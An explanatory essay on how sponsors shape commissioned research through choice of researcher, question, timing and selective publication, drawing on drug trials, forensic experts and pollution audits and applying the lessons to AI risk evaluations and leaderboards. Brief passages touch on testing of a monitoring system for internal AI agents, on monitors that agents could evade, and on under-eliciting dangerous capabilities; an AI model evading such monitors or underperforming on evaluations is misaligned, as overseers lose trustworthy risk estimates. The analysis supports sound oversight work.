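# Selective publication of commissioned research and sponsor influence on estimates, with evaluations of AI risk

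## What commissioned research is and where a sponsor can influence it

Commissioned research is research that an organization requests and supports with money or access. For example, a drug company might pay a hospital to run a trial of its new medicine, or a ministry might order a report on the safety of a pesticide. Much of what regulators and the public know about the dangers of products comes from such research, because a product's maker usually has the most reason to study it and is sometimes the only one that can. This is especially true of artificial intelligence, where a handful of companies control the most advanced models and the records of what those models have done, and employ the staff who understand them. Anyone estimating how dangerous the models are without the companies' cooperation has much less to work with.

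The people who commission a study usually care how it comes out. Researchers have studied whether and how this affects what readers believe, first in work on tobacco and pharmaceuticals and more recently on AI.

### The basic terms

A *sponsor* is the body that pays for a study or grants the access the study needs. Access can matter as much as money. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, takes no funding from AI companies, but it relies on them for access to models and for large amounts of free use. An AI company is therefore a sponsor of METR's work on that company's models. Similarly, in medicine, *Recommendations for a uniform assessment of publication bias related to funding source* includes whether the manufacturer donated the pills among its criteria for classifying trials.

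A *commissioned study* is research that the sponsor's staff or outsiders do at the sponsor's request. One example is a trial that a company runs to win approval for a drug.

The *preferred estimate* is the value that a sponsor would benefit from others believing, or that it already holds publicly. It can be high or low. *Industry Sponsorship bias*, an entry in the online Catalog of Bias, gives an example from statins, which lower cholesterol. Of 65 trials funded by the maker of a newer statin, 66% favoured the newer drug over its rival, compared with 3 of 30 trials funded by the maker of the older drug.

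*Publication bias* is the distortion caused when the direction of a result affects whether it is published. If a company publishes the trials in which its drug worked and withholds the rest, a doctor who reads every published trial will still overestimate how well the drug works.

The *sponsorship effect* is the difference between results obtained with and without an interested sponsor, other things equal. For drug trials, a large review found industry-funded studies 1.27 times as likely as other studies to favour the sponsor's product. Other things may not be equal in that comparison, because companies may pay for trials of the more promising drugs. Their results would then look better even if nobody had pressured the researchers.

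### The life of a commissioned study

Lisa Bero, who studies the conduct of research at the University of Colorado, described a "cycle of bias" at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023). Bias can enter when someone sets the question, chooses the method, runs the study, or decides whether to publish the results in full. For commissioned work, the list should also include the contract at the start and the reception by readers at the end, and bias can enter at any of these stages without anyone falsifying a number.

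The sponsor begins by choosing a question and an investigator to answer it. In one analysis that Bero cited, Coca-Cola was much more likely to fund research on exercise than on sugar. Even if every exercise study is excellent, a reader who counts the studies will get the impression that exercise matters more than sugar. The choice of investigator works in much the same way, because a sponsor can read what the candidates have already published and get some idea of what each is likely to find.

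Next, the parties agree on who owns the data, who sees the draft and who may publish. *Editorial control* is the power to decide what a report concludes and says. A *redaction right* lets the sponsor remove specified kinds of information before the report appears. An exit clause can go further. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) discusses a version for AI companies in which the developer could block the findings altogether, and the public would learn only that an assessment took place, with its purpose and dates. A sponsor may never need to use such a right, because a researcher who knows about it can soften the draft in advance. Some influence also comes from outside the contract. Adrian Hernandez, a clinical researcher at Duke University, told the National Academies workshop that a scientist may drift towards questions that a future sponsor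 would like, and that this influence is harder to track than the present sponsor's.

During the research, a sponsor can influence the result through the study's design. A company can test its drug against a poor dose of a rival drug, test it on patients unlike those who will take it, or avoid comparing it with the rival at all. According to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, a 2006 overview found that most industry-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another drug from the same company, or a different dose of the same drug. All of these trials can report true results without showing doctors whether the new drug is better than those already available.

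The equivalent in AI is the effort testers put into an *evaluation*, a test in which people set a model tasks and score what it does. The evaluations that matter most for risk check for abilities that could endanger public safety, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body. A model's score depends heavily on how hard the testers try to draw out its best performance, which is called elicitation. In October 2024 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model write out its reasoning before answering, or giving it several attempts and keeping the best. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated the models,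 and nothing suggests that the omissions were deliberate. But a tester who wanted a low estimate of danger would only need to leave out the same techniques, and the resulting scores would still be genuine.

Once the results are in, the sponsor can publish them, delay them or never publish them. Bero described internal documents from a drug company that would publish its trials only if they showed a statistically significant benefit. A sponsor can also benefit from delay, which is easier to defend than refusing to publish. Bero's current work on perfluorinated chemicals found that manufacturers were late to publish what they knew about the health effects.

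A sponsor can also influence how published research is edited. The most consequential edit is to the headline measure. Bero and colleagues compared drug companies' internal papers with the published articles and found cases where the main outcome named in advance had been replaced by another that was statistically significant. Both measurements were real. Smaller edits to the abstract or the order of the findings can matter nearly as much, because many people read only the summary. The sponsor does not always make the edits itself. METR disclosed in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four AI companies, that its need for good working relationships with them had affected judgement calls such as which redactions to contest.

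Finally, a sponsor can try to influence how readers judge research. David Michaels, a professor of public health at George Washington University, described to the National Academies workshop how makers of diesel engines responded to two federal studies that linked exhaust to lung cancer in miners. A US law required the government to release the raw data behind research it had funded. Industry consultants reanalyzed the data with different parameters and got a negative result. Because reanalysis is a normal and useful part of science, outsiders cannot easily tell whether one was done honestly or to produce the result a sponsor wanted.

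In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, Ezell and Bucknall apply this history to AI companies and sort the practices by whether a firm shapes what research happens, controls who sees it, affects how far people trust it, or avoids acknowledging the risk at all. Medical journals have a form that covers many of the same issues. Authors use it to report the sponsor's part in design, analysis and writing, and any restrictions on submitting the paper (Embassy of Good Science, *Funding (Sponsorship) bias*).

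One dissenting paper, *The commercialization of the biomedical sciences*, argues that talk of "industry bias" is unhelpful because industry money harms research only through mechanisms that can affect any study, whoever pays. This seems right about the mechanisms. An ambitious professor with a government grant can pick a weak comparison or leave a dull result unpublished, just as a drug company can. But a company that funds a hundred studies of its own product has the same preference in every one, so the biases don't partly cancel out as they would among a hundred professors with different preferences.

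### Innocent reasons for silence

Most unpublished research was left unpublished for reasons other than suppression. Song, Loke and Hooper (2014), in *Why Are Medical and Health-Related Studies Not Being Published?*, collected 54 reports of surveys that asked investigators why their studies were not published. In the median survey, 85% of the unpublished studies had never been submitted to a journal. The most common reason was lack of time or low priority, with a median of 33%. The median was 12% for an unimportant or negative result and 9% for problems with a sponsor, though only four surveys gave a figure for sponsors, and those ranged from 5% to 24%.

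These are investigators' own accounts, and "low priority" can cover many reasons. As Song and colleagues point out, it makes practical sense for a busy researcher to write up the exciting result first, since good journals are more likely to take it. An innocent reason can therefore bias the published record in the same direction as deliberate concealment would. Hernandez gave an example from the sponsor's side: a very large trial, completed in 2011, appeared in a leading journal with "pretty neutral" results, and the sponsor then had little or no interest in paying for further analyses. That is hard to call suppression, but the sponsor would very likely have shown more interest if the results had been strongly favorable.

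Many software tests also go unpublished because they were meant only for the people who ordered them. *Publication and related biases in health services research* describes a survey of academics who had evaluated information systems. About half of the evaluations had appeared in journals, proceedings or books, and roughly a third had not appeared anywhere. The reasons included lack of time, "political or legal reasons" and "study only conducted for internal use". Only 118 of the 722 people approached gave usable answers, so the proportions are rough.

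AI companies have other reasons to withhold findings. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, lists four reasons for redacting a report: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. Public safety has the least precedent in the drug trials. A full account of how testers got a model to help with a weapon, or of which monitoring system an AI agent could evade, would be useful to an attacker. Evaluators also restrict information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that, for work on unreleased models, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with. Legal risk may also discourage companies from commissioning written reports. Charnock and colleagues note that a federal court made the bank Capital One hand over a security consultant's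 report on a breach of its systems.

These silences all look the same from outside. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, found that most do not publicly acknowledge any, so outsiders cannot tell a company that manages its risks well but keeps quiet from one that does not manage them. Companies that speak up get little credit and may attract criticism, so even a well-run company has some reason to say nothing.

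Withholding a result is suppression rather than discretion if the sponsor would not have given the same reason for withholding a pleasing one. A trade secret, for example, remains one whether the model passed or failed. Charnock and colleagues turn this test into a contractual rule that lets a developer redact sensitive details, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Under the rule, the evaluator should also tell readers whether the missing material bears on the conclusions. The rule doesn't settle every case, since the most alarming findings about a model are often the most useful to an attacker. Someone who can see both the full and redacted reports has to judge those cases.

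### Who pays for research on AI risk, and what they might like to hear

Developers do much of the testing themselves. They run evaluations on their own models before and after release, and some now gather the results into a *risk report*, a published argument, with evidence, about how dangerous the company's models are. Anthropic's policy is to publish one every three to six months. The company's own experts draft the report, which covers what the models can do, what protections are in place, how much risk remains and whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and a designated safety officer approve it, and Anthropic publishes a redacted version and commits to disclosing each redaction. The same company is therefore the report's sponsor, researcher, subject and publisher. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, welcomed the added transparency but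 observed that such reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

Developers also let outsiders assess their models. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) presents this as a way to confirm a company's safety claims and add independent methods. Outsiders have mostly tested models remotely before release. In an *embedded assessment*, they usually work in the developer's offices, with access to its systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's. The first took place in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents.

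It can be hard to tell which result a developer would prefer from such work, because it wants customers and investors to think its model highly capable but regulators and the public to think it safe. A high score at finding software flaws, for example, could attract security firms but worry everyone else, and which effect the developer has in mind may depend on what it is selling at the time. Its public positions can also affect which result it prefers. A company that has spent years warning about AI would find it awkward to report that its models pose hardly any danger, and one that has dismissed the warnings would find it just as awkward to report that its models are dangerous.

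Governments pay for evaluations and sometimes run them. Britain's AI Security Institute helps fund METR and also designs its own tests of advanced models. The institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says these tests are meant to give governments an empirical understanding of the models' safety. A government courting investment from AI companies may prefer to hear that their products are safe, but the mandate and budget of a safety agency inside that government depend on there being risks to look for.

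Philanthropic foundations pay for much of the independent work. METR relies mainly on donations from large general-purpose foundations and AI-focused funds, and it refuses gifts from employees of the leading AI companies. Refusing those gifts helps protect it from the companies' preferences. But a foundation set up to reduce a risk has presumably concluded that the risk is serious, and may want others to take it seriously too. Such a foundation would find it slightly embarrassing if research showed that the danger had been overstated, even though that would be good news for the world.

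Foundation funding differs from commercial funding in more than the direction of its possible bias. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* argues that the evidence of harm is strongest for commercial sponsorship and researchers' personal financial stakes, and that everybody comes to research with convictions of some kind. A foundation does not sell a product whose revenue depends on the answer, but it does choose whom to fund and whether to fund them again, and a researcher can usually guess what it believes.

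## Choosing the researcher, the question and the moment

Researchers who can guess what a sponsor wants to hear may lean that way without being asked. This is hard to show outside an experiment. In American courts, psychologists hired by the prosecution tend to rate offenders as more dangerous than psychologists hired by the defence do. But lawyers look for experts who already agree with them, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* points out, so the gap could exist even if being hired didn't change any expert's opinion.

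### Experts who thought they knew their client

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, got around this by deceiving the experts. They offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two standard instruments for assessing offenders if they agreed to come back and score case files for pay. Of the 118 who signed up, 108 returned. A retired lawyer then spoke to them for about 15 minutes, telling half that he worked for the prosecution and half that he worked for the defence. The files supposedly described sex offenders whom a state might confine after their sentences. Everyone scored the same files, which actually came from old cases. Only four of the 108 guessed that something was wrong, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*.

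One of the instruments, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, relies heavily on the expert's judgement of an offender's traits. On each of the three main files, the experts who thought they worked for the prosecution scored the offender about three points higher on average than those who thought they worked for the defence. A score of 30 is the usual mark for danger. The gap between the two groups' averages was as large as 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal distribution, a gap of that size means that a randomly chosen prosecution expert would outscore a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, instead of 50%. The gap was smaller on the other instrument, the Static-99R, which is more standardized.

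Murrie and colleagues also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as might happen at a trial. In 29% of the pairs, the prosecution expert's checklist score was more than six points higher than the defence expert's. Ordinary scoring error should produce such a gap in fewer than 3% of pairs.

Since the two groups differed only in what the lawyer had told them, that must have caused the gap. The experiment can't show whether it worked through loyalty to a team, the hope of more work or simply hearing one side of the case. When Murrie asked experts who was most vulnerable to this bias, those in public jobs suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones. A researcher's sincere assurance that the sponsor had no influence is therefore weak evidence.

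Later experiments have had mixed results. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) describes two sets of experiments that used the same materials, but only one set produced the bias. In the paper's own experiment, 159 psychologists and psychology students read a letter from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court, then an ambiguous summary of a child abuse case. The client did not significantly affect how credible they rated the allegation (p = 0.060), but it did affect which evidence they stressed (p = 0.047). The client explained just under 4% of the variation in both cases, so both results are probably weak signs of the same bias. More than half of the participants were still studying, and they earned a voucher for €5 or €7, so they may have felt less attached to their imaginary client than Murrie's experts did.

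### Auditors who depend on the plants they audit

The experts in Murrie's study earned the same whatever they wrote, but pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat had a financial stake in what they reported. Since 1996 the state has required many industrial plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 plants over two years.

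Under the ordinary system, plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably skipping some of the samples. The researchers sent staff from engineering colleges, without warning, to measure the same pollutants at the same places and find the true levels. For particulates in the air, auditors had reported 7% of plants in the ordinary system as over the legal limit, while the re-checks put 59% over it. The auditors' readings also clustered just under the limit, with 73% falling between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits.

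For the other plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, and had the engineering colleges re-check a random 20% of their readings. In the second year they also paid accurate auditors more. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Fifteen of the 34 audit firms working in the second year had plants under both systems, and comparisons within the same firm showed much the same pattern, so the reform had not simply attracted more honest firms. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, though capping a few extreme readings reduces that figure to between 0.11 and 0.14.

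These changes were introduced together, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from no longer letting the plant choose its auditor. The flat fee, the re-checks and the accuracy bonus may each have contributed. The pollution levels that auditors reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just when the bonus began, which suggests that it had an effect. But the researchers did not randomize that change, and something else that happened at the same time could have caused the jump. They also think the parts depend on each other. Re-checks would be less effective if plants could still hire auditors with a reputation for leniency, and random assignment would be less effective if the fee did not cover the cost of taking samples.

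AI developers also choose their outside evaluators, but Gujarat's 29% is not a sound estimate for them. The auditors there sold a cheap, routine service, and the regulator trusted their reports so little that it hardly used them. An AI evaluator that publishes under its own name has a reputation to lose, and METR, for example, takes no payment from the companies. The Gujarat experiment does show how unreliable audits can become when the client chooses and pays the auditor and expects nobody to check.

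### Selection without pressure

A sponsor can also get its preferred estimate by choosing researchers who would have given it anyway, and researchers sometimes do part of this sorting themselves. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 American forensic psychologists whether they would work on death penalty cases, and for whom. Most (68%) would work for either side or the court, and 20% would take no such cases. Another 9% would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and nobody would do the reverse. Those who refused only the prosecution opposed the death penalty most strongly, with average support of 2.0 on a nine-point scale, compared with 3.3 among those who would work for anyone.

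This sorting alone has a small effect. Neal's figures imply average support of about 3.2 among the psychologists available to the defence and 3.3 among those available to the prosecution. The lawyers' own choices could matter much more, because individual scores ran from 1 to above 6, and a lawyer who knows the experts can pick from either end of that range.

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) shows how such choices can mislead a whole field even if every researcher in it is honest. Its real-world example is a class of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Irregular heartbeats trigger most heart attacks, so some cardiologists in the late 1970s judged a drug by whether it suppressed them, which can be tested in days or weeks. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard wanted to know whether patients lived longer, which takes years to test and costs far more.

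Drug companies mostly funded cardiologists who used the quick measure, such as Joel Morganroth, whose views did not change when he worked with them. When Robert Winkle, another early enthusiast, noticed a potentially deadly side effect and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. The researchers they still funded published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on the regulator's advisory panels. The quick measure became the default even among cardiologists without industry money. In 1989, a large randomized trial showed that the drugs made patients more likely to die. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, possibly hundreds of thousands.

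Holman and Bruner turned this into a simulation to check that the money could have such an effect without changing anybody's mind. It has 20 researchers and two options. Without treatment, patients do well with probability 0.50. With the drug, they do well with probability 0.45, so the drug is the worse choice. The simulation then works as follows:

1. Each researcher gets a method of measuring success, which may flatter either option. The computer draws each method's apparent success rates at random around the true ones. Someone who drew 0.47 for no treatment and 0.49 for the drug would honestly find that the drug works better.
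2. In every round, each researcher tests the option that he or she currently thinks is better, between 50 and 100 times depending on productivity. Researchers share their results and update their beliefs by Bayes's rule.
3. The company funds anyone whose method gives the drug a success rate above 0.48, which is 3 points better than the truth. The money pays for 20 extra tests a round, or 100 in another version, and has no other effect on the researcher.
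4. Now and then a researcher leaves and a newcomer arrives. The newcomer learns the method of someone already there, and the chance of learning from a particular person is that person's share of all the tests.

The last step, replacing researchers who leave, causes much of the harm. Suppose all 20 researchers run 75 tests a round. When one leaves, each of the other 19 has about a 5% chance of training the replacement. If the company pays for 100 extra tests by one of them, that person's chance rises to 175 in 1,525, or about 11%. Over many rounds, methods that make the drug look effective spread, and so does the belief that it works. More company money makes the group less likely to settle on the right answer. If everyone starts with the same sound method, the company has no favorable method to fund, and its money has no effect.

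Money from an independent source can make this worse. Holman and Bruner added a public funder that supports productive researchers, meaning those who run more than 75 tests a round. A researcher who would run 60 alone but runs 80 with the company's help gets public money as well. The public funder therefore unintentionally favours the company's preferred methods. When it ignored the tests the company had paid for, its money made the group more accurate.

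A simulation can show that a mechanism is enough to produce a result, but not how often it does so in practice. These simulated researchers also take each other's results at face value, whereas real researchers argue about methods. Lown had warned about the drugs in 1979, and many researchers with industry funding later helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. Still, the model suggests that hiring people of integrity may not solve the problem, because every researcher in it already has integrity. A foundation or government that funded only the methods it liked would also have the same effect as a company that did so.

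### Choosing the comparison

A sponsor's choice of question can produce results that seem to contradict each other. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (2006), by Heres, Davis and colleagues, reviewed trials in which drug companies paid to compare newer antipsychotics with each other. The sponsor's own drug tended to win. All three results in the title are possible because the trials often measured different things. Davis told Gulf News in *Are drug studies fudged?* that some trials used the poor doses already mentioned and others used whichever statistics suited the sponsor.

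Sponsored trials can still be informative when analysts pool them carefully. *A meta-analysis of head-to-head comparisons of second-generation antipsychotics* pooled 78 studies with 13,558 participants. Olanzapine did better than risperidone, and both did better than quetiapine, so two of the three claims in the circle were supported. The results changed little when the analysts allowed for industry sponsorship. However, the meta-analysis left out trials in which doctors or patients knew which drug was being given, because such trials had favoured the sponsor.

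### What AI companies study

For AI, the main evidence on the choice of questions comes from counting papers. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers used a language model to help classify 1,178 of the papers as work on safety and reliability, and sorted these by subject. They divided credit for shared papers according to how many authors each institution had on the paper.

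Safety research made up 16% of the companies' papers, compared with 12% of the universities'. But the companies concentrated on training models to behave as intended and on testing them, mostly before release, while research on bias came mainly from the universities. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with harm from AI in everyday use, in areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. Only 4% of all the companies' papers and 6% of all the universities' papers matched. The companies had 8 papers on misinformation and 9 on medicine, while the universities had 53 on each. Neither group had published anything in the sample on users becoming addicted to chatbots or forming relationships with them.

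The difference between 4% and 6% is small, and commercial interest may not explain all of it. Universities that run hospitals will write more about medicine. The universities' figure is low partly because they can't see how people use the companies' products. In proportion to their output, the companies also published about twice as much as the universities on factual and coding errors, even though these errors embarrass the companies. This may be because companies study the faults that customers complain about. Customers are likely to notice a made-up court case but may never notice that a chatbot has been unusually persuasive.

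Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and AI companies' belief that the greatest danger is a future model acting on its own. Counting papers can't show which is responsible, since either could lead a company to study its models more than its customers. Either way, the companies produced about 30% of the papers in the sample but received about 60% of the citations, so other researchers are more likely to take up the companies' questions. As with Coca-Cola's exercise studies, the published estimates may all be correct, but some risks may have no good estimate.

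Writing a test is another way of choosing the question. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) list conflict of interest among the main difficulties when companies assess their own models, and propose nine criteria for deciding who should write which test. But writing a good test also takes information and skill, which favours the companies.

### Choosing the date

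A sponsor that has no say over the researcher or the question may still control when measurements are taken. In Gujarat, auditors arranged their visits in advance under both systems, so a plant could turn on its filters or run its boiler more gently that day. An honest auditor would then accurately record unusually low emissions. This probably doesn't explain most of the false reports that Duflo and colleagues found, because it would be hard for so many plants to get readings just under the limit by adjusting their equipment. But it would have made some plants look cleaner than they were, and no check on the auditor's honesty would have caught it.

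An AI developer that decides when a review happens has similar options. It could invite reviewers just after fixing a known weakness, or just before giving its AI agents new permissions. It could give them an early version of a model that will be more capable by the time it is released. Or it could give them access so close to the launch that they have no time to draw out the model's best performance.

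The effect of choosing the date depends on how much the results vary over time and how well the developer can predict them. Suppose a company's monitoring system misses 20% of attacks on average, but staff keep changing it, so the monthly figure has a standard deviation of 5 points. A review in a random month would give 20% on average. If the company can choose among four months and knows which will be best, the expected result is about 15%, because the lowest of four random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.03 standard deviations below the mean. If the company's own tests have a correlation of only 0.5 with what the reviewers would find, the expected reduction halves and the expected result is about 17.4%. In general, the expected reduction is *r* × *c* × *s*, where *r* is that correlation, *s* is the standard deviation over time, and *c* is 0.56 for two possible dates, 1.03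 for four and 1.54 for ten.

No published study seems to have measured this effect in AI reviews, and developers often have good reasons to prefer one date to another. Reviewers who test an unfinished safeguard, for example, will learn little beyond the fact that it is unfinished. A fixed schedule removes much of the choice, though a commitment to report every three to six months, such as Anthropic's, still leaves a window of several months. A longer visit also helps, because a company would find it harder to behave unusually well for three weeks than for a day, but if it sets the dates, it can still choose a favourable period.

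## How withholding results shifts the published estimate

A sponsor with no say over the researcher, the question or the date may still see a result before deciding whether to release it. The effect on the published estimate depends on the rule the sponsor follows, and for simple rules a reader can calculate it with basic arithmetic.

### Publishing only results above a cut-off

Suppose many equally careful studies measure the same quantity, and the sponsor publishes only the results above some cut-off. Call the true value μ, the cut-off *c* and the standard error σ. The standard error is the typical distance between a study's result and the truth due to chance alone. If the results follow a normal distribution, the average published result is

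μ + σ × φ(*a*) / (1 − Φ(*a*)), where *a* = (*c* − μ) / σ.

Here *a* is how far the cut-off lies above the true value, in standard errors. φ(*a*) is the height of the standard bell curve at that point, and Φ(*a*) is the share of the curve's area to the left of it, so 1 − Φ(*a*) is the share of studies the sponsor publishes.

For a drug that does nothing, μ is 0, and we can set σ to 1. If the company publishes only the trials in which the drug appears to help at all, *c* is 0. Half of the trials are then published, φ(0) is 0.399, and the average published benefit is 0.399 / 0.5, or about 0.80 standard errors. A reader who averages the published trials would find this benefit even though the drug does nothing and the company reported each of those trials honestly.

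If the sponsor prefers low numbers, the published estimate shifts by the same amount in the opposite direction. Suppose a system for monitoring AI agents actually misses 20% of attacks, and each test of it has a standard error of 4 percentage points. If the developer publishes only results below 20%, the published average will be about 16.8%.

A stricter cut-off for publication moves the average published result further from the true effect. The usual cut-off for statistical significance is 1.96 standard errors. The table gives the average published result for several true effects, all measured in standard errors.

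| True effect | Average published result, cut-off 0 | Average published result, cut-off 1.96 | Share of studies published, cut-off 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 2.34 | 2.5% |
| 1 | 1.29 | 2.49 | 17% |
| 2 | 2.06 | 2.77 | 52% |
| 3 | 3.00 | 3.27 | 85% |

With the stricter cut-off, the published averages for a useless drug and for one with a true effect of 2 are only 0.43 apart. The share of studies that get published would distinguish the two drugs much better, but a reader who sees only the published studies doesn't know how many others there were.

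Few sponsors withhold every unfavourable result. If the true effect and the cut-off are both 0, and the company publishes all its favourable results and a fraction *q* of the others, the shift of 0.80 shrinks to 0.80 × (1 − *q*) / (1 + *q*). Publishing one unfavourable result in ten leaves a shift of 0.65, and publishing half of them leaves 0.27. In this case the shift depends only on the ratio between the two publication rates, so a company that publishes 50% of its favourable results and 5% of the others also shifts the average by 0.65.

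### Publishing the best of several

A sponsor can also run several tests and publish the most favourable. If *k* independent tests of the same thing each have standard error σ, the highest result is on average σ × *e* above the truth. The constant *e* is the same as for choosing among dates, and is about 1.16 for five tests, 1.54 for ten, 1.87 for 20 and 2.25 for 50, so five tests give a sponsor about half the benefit of 50.

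Tests are rarely independent. If every pair of results has correlation ρ, the gain from choosing the best result is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), because an error shared by all the tests shifts every result equally and doesn't affect which one is best. At a correlation of 0.75, the best of ten results is on average only 0.77 standard errors too high.

The same bias can arise even when nobody withholds results. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that the top score on a public ranking of AI models tends to be too high, because the top model has usually been lucky as well as good. This happens even on private tests, which developers cannot tune their models to pass. Readers of a public ranking can see how many models competed and allow for this, but they cannot do so when a developer compares models internally and publishes only the best result.

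### The 27 variants

The best-documented case in AI concerns Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a public ranking of models. A user types a request, two anonymous models answer, and the user votes for the better answer. The site turns the votes into scores, and a model that leads another by 50 points beats it about 57% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had been testing unreleased models on the site and publishing only the score of the model they released. The researchers sampled 5,864 match-ups between January and March 2025 and asked each model who had made it. They counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate ranking for models that handle images. According to the paper's conference abstract, the provider with 27 variants then made one model public, in second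 place. Several of the authors work for Cohere, which competes on the same ranking, so they also had an interest in the findings.

Nobody outside Meta and LMArena knows what the 27 variants scored, so Singh and colleagues estimated the gain by simulation. In their simulation, choosing the best of 20 differing variants raised the score by about 50 points, though one summary line in the paper gives 100 points for ten variants. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the 100-point figure. LMArena's own simulation showed a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which raises the win rate by less than two percentage points.

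Much of this disagreement is about what to count. LMArena simulated 50 copies of the same model, whose scores differ only by luck. Singh and colleagues calculate a gain of 17.7 points for that case, but they use a common approximation that is too high for 50 tests. With 3,000 votes, the standard error is about 6.3 points, and multiplying it by 2.25 gives 14 points, not far from LMArena's 11.

The larger figure comes from variants that really differ in quality. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators fairly object that finding a better variant is "part of a benchmark's job". Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, Singh and colleagues' illustrative value. Adding the 6.3 points of noise gives a total standard deviation of about 21, because the squares add. The best of 27 variants would then score about 42 points above the average. Luck would account for 6.3²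 / 21² of that, or about 4 points. The other 38 would be real, in the sense that voters prefer the chosen variant.

A real gain for one model can still mislead someone comparing companies. In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, a developer with weaker models on average overtook a stronger rival because it could pick from several private variants while the rival submitted one. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, complained that the withdrawn scores would also have shown how well each company was building useful models.

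Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlap, and the gap looks like ordinary noise. But that doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that can choose which score to publish can pick the higher one.

The operators said that any provider could test several variants, and they promised to mark some scores as provisional. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), every model that a company tested anonymously before release has a preliminary score until it has enough fresh votes. Fresh votes reduce the part of the gain that is due to luck. If the site pools old and new votes, adding 3,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones would halve that part. Companies may still test several variants, see the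 results privately and withdraw any they dislike, so the public doesn't learn how many they tested.

Whether a developer selects among models or among tests matters a great deal for estimating risk, even though the published number could be identical in both cases. A developer that builds ten versions of a model, tests each for dangerous behaviour and releases the one with the best result has probably released a safer model, even if the score slightly overstates its safety. If the developer instead tests one model ten times and publishes the most reassuring result, the model is no safer, and the apparent improvement comes entirely from the choice of result.

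### What a reader can infer from silence

Readers who expect a sponsor to withhold bad news can allow for it, and in one well-known argument this makes withholding pointless. Suppose each of many developers knows its model's risk score, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. A developer can publish its score or withhold it, but it can't lie. If nobody published, readers would assume that every model had the average score of 50, so any developer with a lower score would do better to publish. Once those developers have published, the remaining scores are between 50 and 100, and readers assume an average of 75. Developers between 50 and 75 now do better to publish as well, which raises the average unpublished score to 87.5. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the developer with the worst score has no reason to publish.

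Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a general version in which a salesman knows facts about a product and a buyer must decide how much to buy. The salesman may conceal facts but not misreport them. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by acting differently, the buyer assumes the worst about anything the salesman leaves out, and the salesman discloses everything relevant. Milgrom credits the economist Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

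Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only a few of the facts. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the most favourable facts and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. A summary that gives only a report's best findings need not fool such a buyer, provided he knows how many findings there were.

Milgrom noted that unravelling depends on a strong assumption, that the buyer can check the statement "I have reported everything I know". In practice a reader often can't tell whether a silent company has a bad result or no result. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers keep quiet about facts that would move the share price without affecting the company's future earnings. Dye argued that investors don't know whether a manager has any such information, so a manager with bad news can hide among managers who have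 no news. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives a similar example, in which a seller's tests are sometimes inconclusive and a seller who knows the product is poor says nothing, as if the tests had shown nothing.

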